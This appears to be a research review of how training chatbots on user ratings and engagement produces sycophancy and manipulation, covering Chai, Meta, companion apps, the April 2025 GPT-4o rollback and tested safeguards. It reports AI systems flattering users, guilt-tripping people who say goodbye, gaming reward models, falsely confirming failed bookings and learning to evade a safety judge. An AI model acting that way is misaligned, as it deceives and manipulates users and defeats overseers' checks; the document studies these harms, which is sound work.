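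In separate tests without participants, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time under repeated pressure to accept a wrong one, compared with 60% for the normal version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. If they disliked the way it was expressed, a more tactful model might stay as accurate without losing approval.

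Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence that people can penalize flattery. They gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants found a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the normal version, by 0.07 and 0.03 points. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though that difference could be due to chance. This choice is more informative than an ordinary rating because it had real consequences for some participants.

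Conlon and Schwardmann don't conclude that people dislike sycophancy in itself. Their normal chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they suggest that current models may be close to the level of sycophancy people like best. The task probably matters too. Someone deciding how to invest can use counterarguments, while someone describing a quarrel may mostly want support.

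Together, the experiments suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from criticizing people to supporting them about as much as current models do, and that it levels off or falls slightly as the chatbot becomes more supportive than that. None of the experiments found that most people preferred to be corrected.

### What this means for training

If approval levels off at the amount of flattery models already give, training on average ratings is unlikely to make them flatter everyone more. But it could make a candid model less candid. A developer who released something like Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version and then trained it on satisfaction ratings would push it back towards agreement.

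A small preference among real users would change a model much more slowly than the simulated users did, unless the developer optimized harder or for longer. Suppose that users approve of 85% of supportive replies and 80% of candid ones. Each round of the simple training in the booking example would then multiply the odds of a supportive reply by 85 ÷ 80, or about 1.06, instead of by four, so the odds would take about 11 rounds to double.

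Averages can also hide a group that wants more flattery. Each sycophantic version in these experiments followed the same instructions with everyone. If extra flattery made a tenth of users 20 points more willing to return and everyone else 4 points less willing, the average would fall by 1.6 points, about as much as Conlon and Schwardmann found. But a model that gave extra flattery only to that tenth would raise the average by 2 points. Training can produce such a model if the model can tell who these users are, as it did in simulation when they were only 2% of the population. No experiment has tested whether real users reveal this preference clearly enough for a model to identify them.

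The harmful cases are rare, but a model trained on ratings from a large service would still see many of them. Even at the rate found in ordinary use, 563,612 rated conversations would include about 2,700 in which Claude could have distorted someone's beliefs. Asking for ratings later might help with messages that users come to regret. It would help less with false beliefs, because users who held them still gave a thumbs up.

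## Chatbots tuned on live engagement at Chai and Meta

Real users sometimes reward flattery and false reassurance, and some companies optimize chatbots on those users' reactions. Two of them, Chai Research and Meta, have published results from live products, where they carefully measured engagement but did not measure manipulation. On Chai's companion app, conversations became longer and more people came back. Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, and it earned more of them but also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

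### Chai's reward model

Users of the Chai app talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to make these conversations more engaging without paying annotators. They used pseudo-labels, which mark a reply as good or bad according to what the user did next. They tried three rules for calling a reply good:

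- the user sent at least one more message (or two, in some versions)
- the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply
- the user gave the reply enough stars, out of four.

They then trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model tuned on novels, stayed the same. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot produced four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

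The reward model only chooses among four candidate replies when the chatbot answers, which limits its effect. If the chatbot wrote a clingy reply 5% of the time, at least one of the four candidates would be clingy about 19% of the time, so even a reward model that always preferred clingy replies could not raise the rate above 19%. The rate also wouldn't grow from round to round, whereas it would if Chai trained the chatbot on the selected replies, which Irvine and colleagues named as their next step.

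They compared the versions in A/B tests, using groups of at least 10,000 new users to measure retention. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

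These are relative gains, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to 13%. The version with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention, possibly because some replies keep people writing without making them want to come back.

In other tests with more training data, the gain in conversation length reached about 50%. The abstract reports a gain of up to 70%, which is higher than any single figure in the results. It may come from compounding the 50% gain with the roughly 14% gain from choosing among 16 candidate responses instead of four, which would give 71%.

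Star ratings were much less useful. About 84% were already four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1%, which could be due to chance. A company in this position has good reason to optimize on what users do rather than what they say they like.

Under the first rule, if a user says goodnight and the chatbot says goodnight back, its reply counts as bad when the user leaves, as users usually do. If the chatbot instead says that it has something to confess, and the user asks what, the reply counts as good. Irvine and colleagues reported results on conversation length, retries and retention, but not what the chosen replies said, so their results don't show whether the reward model chose replies like this.

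Chai has continued to optimize for engagement. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), its paper on combining several models in one chatbot, again measures quality by engagement and retention. On the *Applied Research* page of its website, Chai lists training from human feedback among its methods and says that only better AI increases "metrics such as monetization and engagement."

Chai Research now also changes the model itself. Its *AI Post Training* describes sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and advertises a talk about models "optimizing for user retention". It doesn't specify the reward. But reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of reply common, so the limit that came from selecting among only four candidates no longer applies.

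### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal because it was clearly positive, plentiful and linked to retention. They compared people's feedback on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the rate at which a person gave hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

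The researchers controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but the link between giving hearts and returning is still a correlation. People who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and return more often. If so, prompting them to give more hearts won't make them return more often.

The team trained a reward model on a million examples from the live product to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they added positive examples until these made up a tenth of the data. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts (a correlation of 0.95). Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the reward model, together with other checks, to decide which models to release. But it penalized some justified refusals and was poor at telling factual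 replies from false ones, so a false answer could score as well as a true one if both were warm.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
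|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, a difference far too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain. It only just reaches significance in a calculation that treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many prompts.

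Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The gap between two scores is more informative. In this type of reward model, a gap of d means that annotators should prefer the better reply with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The gap between the first and last versions is 0.25, which implies that annotators would prefer the version without the heart reward 56% of the time.

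Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The versions trained on hearts were also more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length.

### A shallow trick and an unexplained gain

The repeated goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The heart-trained versions learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye, and again after each further message. In another example, the reply to a greeting was "It was nice chatting with you."

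This is feedback gaming. It arose from ordinary training on real users' reactions, without any instruction to seek hearts this way, so it is important evidence that feedback gaming emerges outside simulations too. But the trick was a verbal habit that the researchers noticed by reading replies, and it deceived nobody. It also tended to end conversations, which is the opposite of what a company seeking engagement wants. The result would be fairly reassuring if the training had produced nothing else.

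The goodbyes explain very little of the gain in hearts, though. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if adding the word doubled a reply's chance of a heart, hearts would increase by only about 2%, not the observed 28%. Farewells without the word may account for some of the rest, and Han and colleagues think the model's more positive tone mattered most.

A more positive tone may mean that the assistant became more pleasant, or that it sided with more people in their quarrels, which also earns higher ratings. Relationship support was one of the areas where hearts rose most. The researchers tracked tone with a sentiment classifier, which would score both changes as more positive. They did not measure flattery or whether users ended up with false beliefs, and they acknowledge that reading replies by hand can miss subtler changes.

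### Fifteen generations of AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeated the same cycle with the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch. In each round, annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, often in conversations taken from real users. The team trained reward models on the rankings, used them to train a new chatbot, and compared it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test.

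Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. Some versions also added pictures, so not all of the increase came from better conversation.

Signals from users had a smaller role in training. The team built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or write again within ten minutes, and used them to help pick which replies the chatbot should imitate. It decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because they were too easy to game. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictor scored flattery highly. Users also rarely rewarded clarifying questions, so the predictor scored long answers above them. The hearts were also skewed towards the end of conversations.

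The A/B tests caught a problem with version 12. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but engagement per active user fell 2.9%. The chatbot had also started to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they now try to keep that win rate below 65%.

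Version 12 failed the test because it scored well with the reward model but didn't please users. A chatbot that kept people talking by making them feel guilty would pass, because it would raise the engagement that the test measures.

The team did track other qualities. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues count both as improvements, and for many users they probably were. But a more sycophantic chatbot could show the same changes, since it would praise more and warn less. Meta also used safety classifiers and adversarial testing, but the paper lists no quality measure for flattery, deception or pressure to stay.

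Like Chai, Meta and OpenAI, the Chinese company MiniMax trains on such signals. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on its models, describes training for role-play on "implicit and explicit feedback from real product interactions". MiniMax first applies statistical corrections to remove biases from these signals, and monitors the training for signs of reward hacking. Less is known about Character.AI and Replika, two of the most popular companion apps, whose methods Nie and colleagues describe as opaque.

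### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A companion app can prolong a conversation by making it harder for the user to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to 200 goodbyes per app.

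The share they judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, had none. The paper's average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The definition of manipulation is also broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which many people would consider friendly.

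The researchers then tested examples of five tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep writing. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
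|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

(The remaining 3% or so of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye.)

All five tactics kept people writing for longer. The 14-fold increase reported in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) is so large partly because people wrote very little after an ordinary farewell. The strongest tactic, the promise of one more thing, added only three or four messages and less than a minute and a half, though a companion app can use it every evening.

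The promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation out of curiosity, while the other tactics made them angry enough to answer back. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where participants kept writing, they repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant wrote, "You can't stop me". Under Chai's first rule from 2023, that message would have marked the chatbot's reply as engaging.

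### Did optimization produce these farewells?

Nobody has established what causes the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" the moment of farewell, but they tested finished products and leave open whether the cause is optimization, the developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning.

Optimization is a plausible cause, because a reward for continued conversation favours any reply that stops people from leaving. Meta's hearts had the opposite effect because users gave them at the end of conversations. In both cases, whether the incentive is to prolong the conversation or end it depends on which moment the signal rewards.

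The differences between the apps don't fit this explanation well. Chai has published the most direct account of optimizing for continued conversation, yet of the five apps that used the tactics, it used them least often. It has also optimized for retention, which may discourage clinginess if clingy replies drive people away. The other companies may optimize just as hard without publishing anything, so this comparison is weak evidence.

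The mix of tactics is also odd for an optimized system. Promising one more thing kept people writing longest and did not increase their intention to quit, so a chatbot trained on either engagement or retention should favour it, but it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies in the apps. Pleas such as "I exist solely for you" were more common, at 21%, although they were the least effective at keeping people writing and made them much more likely to say they would quit. Regular users who are attached to a companion might react differently from paid participants who have just started talking to one, and the experiments tried only one wording of each tactic. Still, the pattern looks more like imitation of clingy characters than a strategy refined by feedback.

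Clingy replies can come from a character's description or from the model's training data. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create the characters on Character.ai. A character described as a possessive boyfriend may grab someone's arm because of that description. Such lines are also common in the novels that language models learn from. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies, but Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose and probably in its prompts, so its result doesn't identify the cause either.

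A company could test whether engagement training makes its chatbot guilt-trip users who say goodbye by sending the same goodbyes to the versions from before and after training, with the same characters and prompts. If guilt trips were already common before the training and disappeared when the character's description changed, the prompt would be the likely cause. Meta could run this comparison across 15 generations of one chatbot, if it has kept them.

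## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's two published accounts of what went wrong, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then launched it because people in a test liked it. The case is unusually well documented, but OpenAI has never published an experiment showing how much the ratings contributed.

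### Five days in April

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Over the weekend, users posted examples of the new behaviour. When one claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT replied, "That's incredibly powerful" (Fortune, 29 April). Another jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". The cafe example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a more dangerous example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the chatbot praised a user for stopping medication. OpenAI acknowledged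 that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to tone the model down quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt could only be a stopgap, because the update had changed the model itself. Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI had released new weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as well as new instructions.

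### How a new reward can weaken an old one

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it first trains a model to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several rewards score each reply on criteria such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

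The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose training scores each reply by

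total = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

where w is the weight on thumbs. Suppose also that a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 0.6 higher on the thumbs reward. If w is 0.2, the candid reply still wins by 0.04 (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6). Once w exceeds 0.25, the flattering reply wins, and training makes flattery more common.

Adding memory lets the chatbot praise whatever a particular user cares about. If w stays at 0.2 and memory raises the flattering reply's advantage on thumbs from 0.6 to 0.9, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher overall than the candid one. The candid reply scored higher with the thumbs reward alone. It would also score higher with memory alone, because the extra approval doesn't affect the score without a thumbs reward. A team that tested the two changes separately would therefore have found no problem.

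These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its real weights. The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

### The launch decision

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of the update down to a handful and A/B tested them on some users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

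The table shows the checks OpenAI had in place and how the update did on them.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some said it felt slightly off |
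| A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the launch process |

A few experts had misgivings about the model, but its scores were good, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI launched it, and later wrote that it had done so because of the positive signals from users and that this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both used similar signals, so flattery that got approval in training would get it again in the test. Meta's A/B test had revealed a faulty chatbot only because engagement fell, whereas HH did well on both user approval and daily return rates.

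This also casts doubt on OpenAI's first proposed remedy, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether someone comes back the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs up, and it favoured HH too. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help if people tired of flattery, but Ibrahim and colleagues saw no sign of that over three weeks.

Users in the test liked HH, but the public reaction was very bad. The people who complained on social media may not have been typical users. Screenshots may also have changed how people saw the praise. In a test, each user sees only their own conversations and may take a compliment seriously, but it means less once they see the model calling other people's business plans brilliant as well. OpenAI has not released the ratings from that weekend, which would show whether ordinary users also objected.

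The two main sources also differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found before launch that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody entered the complaint in the formal test results.

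OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it.

### How much did the ratings contribute?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They describe no experiment behind this finding.

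Researchers usually find out which change caused a behavior by running an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results. OpenAI says it made other changes besides the three it named, but it would not need to train every combination, because it tests many adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept those versions, it could score them for sycophancy now, but it has published no such comparison.

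The evidence that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic is circumstantial. The explanation is plausible, since people in experiments rate agreement above criticism, and Meta's assistant became more positive when the company trained it to earn hearts. GPT-4o also changed in the direction we would expect from training on thumbs ratings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic. Those included the previous version, a late-March model known as GG, which ChatGPT ran on after the rollback. Since OpenAI says it introduced the thumbs reward with the April update, something else must have made GG sycophantic.

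Another kind of user feedback may have shaped the update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI developed GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using these signals in later updates. According to the Journal, some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

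This account makes it less likely that the thumbs reward alone was responsible, and more likely that user feedback in general was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. The company had already been training on users' preferences in a different form, which may explain the delay. But the Journal's report doesn't isolate the effect of LUPO either, and GG's habits could have come from annotators or from the replies it learned to imitate.

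### Sycophancy or manipulation?

The update was clearly sycophantic. To count as manipulation, it would also have to bypass or impair people's reasoning, and much of the flattery was too crude for that. Users recognized it within days, and those who made fun of it still had their judgement intact. The writer Tim Urban, for example, gave the chatbot some chapters of a manuscript and joked that its feedback made him feel like Mark Twain. No published evidence shows that the model singled out susceptible users the way chatbots trained on simulated users did.

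The people who posted jokes had noticed the sycophancy, but Cheng and colleagues found that users often mistake it for objectivity. If someone sincerely believes they are a prophet, a reply that treats the belief as a breakthrough may remove the last doubt that would have led them to ask a friend or a doctor. Such a reply exploits a weakness, whether or not the model is aware of doing so. OpenAI also described conduct that went beyond praise, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse, which works on their emotions at the expense of their reasoning.

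Manipulation is harder to prove under definitions that require intent, since the model may simply have learned to agree with users because agreement scored well. Michael Klenk's definition, which is based on indifference to reasons, would still cover such a model.

Some critics accuse the company instead. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become important measures there. However, OpenAI withdrew HH within days even though it had done well on those measures, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to flatter people into staying. Recklessness fits the record better, since the company launched HH despite a warning from its own staff.

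Some conversations were probably manipulative, such as the one with the supposed prophet, but for most users the update was probably only sycophantic. Nobody has measured how it changed people's beliefs. OpenAI could estimate this by grading conversations from that weekend and the week before for signs of distorted beliefs, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude conversations.

### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

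GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the rollback because OpenAI went back only as far as GG, an earlier version whose gains in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

HH was live for at most five days, so it can't explain most of these cases. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also begun receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody else had. If sycophancy contributed to these crises, the versions that stayed in use for months matter more than HH, which OpenAI withdrew.

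Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and PolitiFact reports that seven more suits followed that November. The plaintiffs in the November suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press. These allegations concern the model as a whole, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, not just the April update.

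State governments have since taken up the issue. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about user engagement and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Eight other states sued the company in October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also allege that sycophancy and imitated emotion are evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

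To prove this, the states would need to show what OpenAI intended, and a post-mortem that identifies a badly weighted reward as the cause doesn't show intent. In June, after Florida and a bereaved mother sued, OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people concerned to seek real-world help (Fortune, 2026).

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. The Free Press Journal reports that Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o disappeared. In over 33% of the posts, users called the chatbot more than a tool, and in 22% they described it as a companion. The people who post in such a week are the most upset, so these figures are weak evidence about users in general.

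OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be about 800,000 of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, though *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number at about 100,000. The percentage understates demand because people on the free version couldn't choose GPT-4o. The #keep4o campaign condemned the decision as a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (#keep4o movement, 2026).

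The protests show that a minority can be strongly attached to a model that many others found annoying, but not that GPT-4o had manipulated its defenders. Some told OpenAI that they used it for creative work, and liking a warm style is not a sign of impaired reasoning. But the protests were also a form of user feedback, and OpenAI says that the reaction "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Optional controls are a sensible compromise because they let some people have a warmer chatbot without imposing it on everyone, though they don't protect users who want more agreement than is good for them.

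### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

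These are large improvements, and the live figures suggest that they carried over to ordinary use. The figures might overstate the change if the same scoring method produced both the training reward and the test results, because a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method detects.

OpenAI still uses user feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says that it "changed how we use feedback", without specifying how, and that it is getting better at measuring long-term usefulness. It still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI also continuously trained GPT-5's router, the program that decides which model answers each message, on signals that included users' preferences.

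Commercial pressure has pushed the other way. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and called for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. That phrase could mean correcting for users' taste for flattery or relying more heavily on their ratings.

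By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing tests for some related harms but no separate sycophancy score. It may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can no longer track the score from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models, reports on long conversations in which simulated users try to draw the model into harmful replies about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance. OpenAI states in the card that the training data include information from users, but not whether users' ratings are used as a reward.

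In the card's self-harm conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models. OpenAI released it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the disparity. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a live test than to a warning from before launch, but this time the test measured harmful replies rather than whether people liked the model. That made the result a much better reason to go ahead, though its strength depends on the size of the experiment, because few users are in crisis at any one time. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test of 10,000.

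## Safeguards tested against feedback gaming

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised stricter reviews before launch. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the training data or the reward so that a model doesn't learn to game feedback. In simulations, Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and filtering out harmful conversations. Neither worked reliably, and each sometimes made the remaining manipulation harder to detect. Changing the reward looks more promising, but most of the evidence for it also comes from simulations.

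### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues added human judgements about safe replies to each round of training. These came from two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people had compared two replies to the same message. The preferred replies served as positive examples and the rejected ones as negative examples. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, and PKU-SafeRLHF was not much better than HH-RLHF.

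This is probably because the two kinds of data don't conflict. The safety examples train a model to refuse requests such as help building a weapon, while the user ratings train it to encourage a smoker who wants permission to smoke. A model can do both, and these models had already shown that they could treat two kinds of user differently.

### Filtering conversations with a judge

The filter was a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

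- a general instruction to identify harmful replies
- a written set of principles to judge replies by
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed replies used as negative examples instead of being thrown away.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the score and the negative examples didn't add up when the two were combined. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge's input included the tool's error message, and its instructions gave hiding such errors as an example of deception.

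A little arithmetic shows how a filter can replace one trick with another. A reply becomes a positive example only if the user approves of it and the judge lets it through. Suppose the rates are as follows:

| Reply to a failed booking | User approves | Judge passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmation | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Talking the user out of the trip | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Admitting the error | 20% | 100% | 20% |

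With the filter, false confirmations earn less reward than admissions, so they die out. But training then favors whatever the judge overlooks, which here is talking the user out of the trip. Each round multiplies the odds of this, relative to admitting the error, by 45 ÷ 20, or 2.25. If the chatbot starts by talking the user out of the trip once for every 99 admissions, after six rounds it will do so more often than it admits the error.

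The results in therapy talk and politics are more surprising, because the conversations that passed the judge were much less harmful than the chatbot's typical output. The chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. Williams and colleagues note that it had trained only on borderline cases that the judge rated harmless.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strongly a reply encourages a harmful wish, and the judge vetoes every reply above 5. At first the replies average 3, with a standard deviation of 1, so only 2% exceed the limit. Gameable users prefer encouragement, so the top-rated sixteenth of the replies that pass will average 4.6, just below the limit. If training on those replies raises the model's average to 4.6 and its replies stay as varied as before, 36% of the next batch will exceed the limit. After another round, 48% will, even though no reply above 5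 was ever in the training data.

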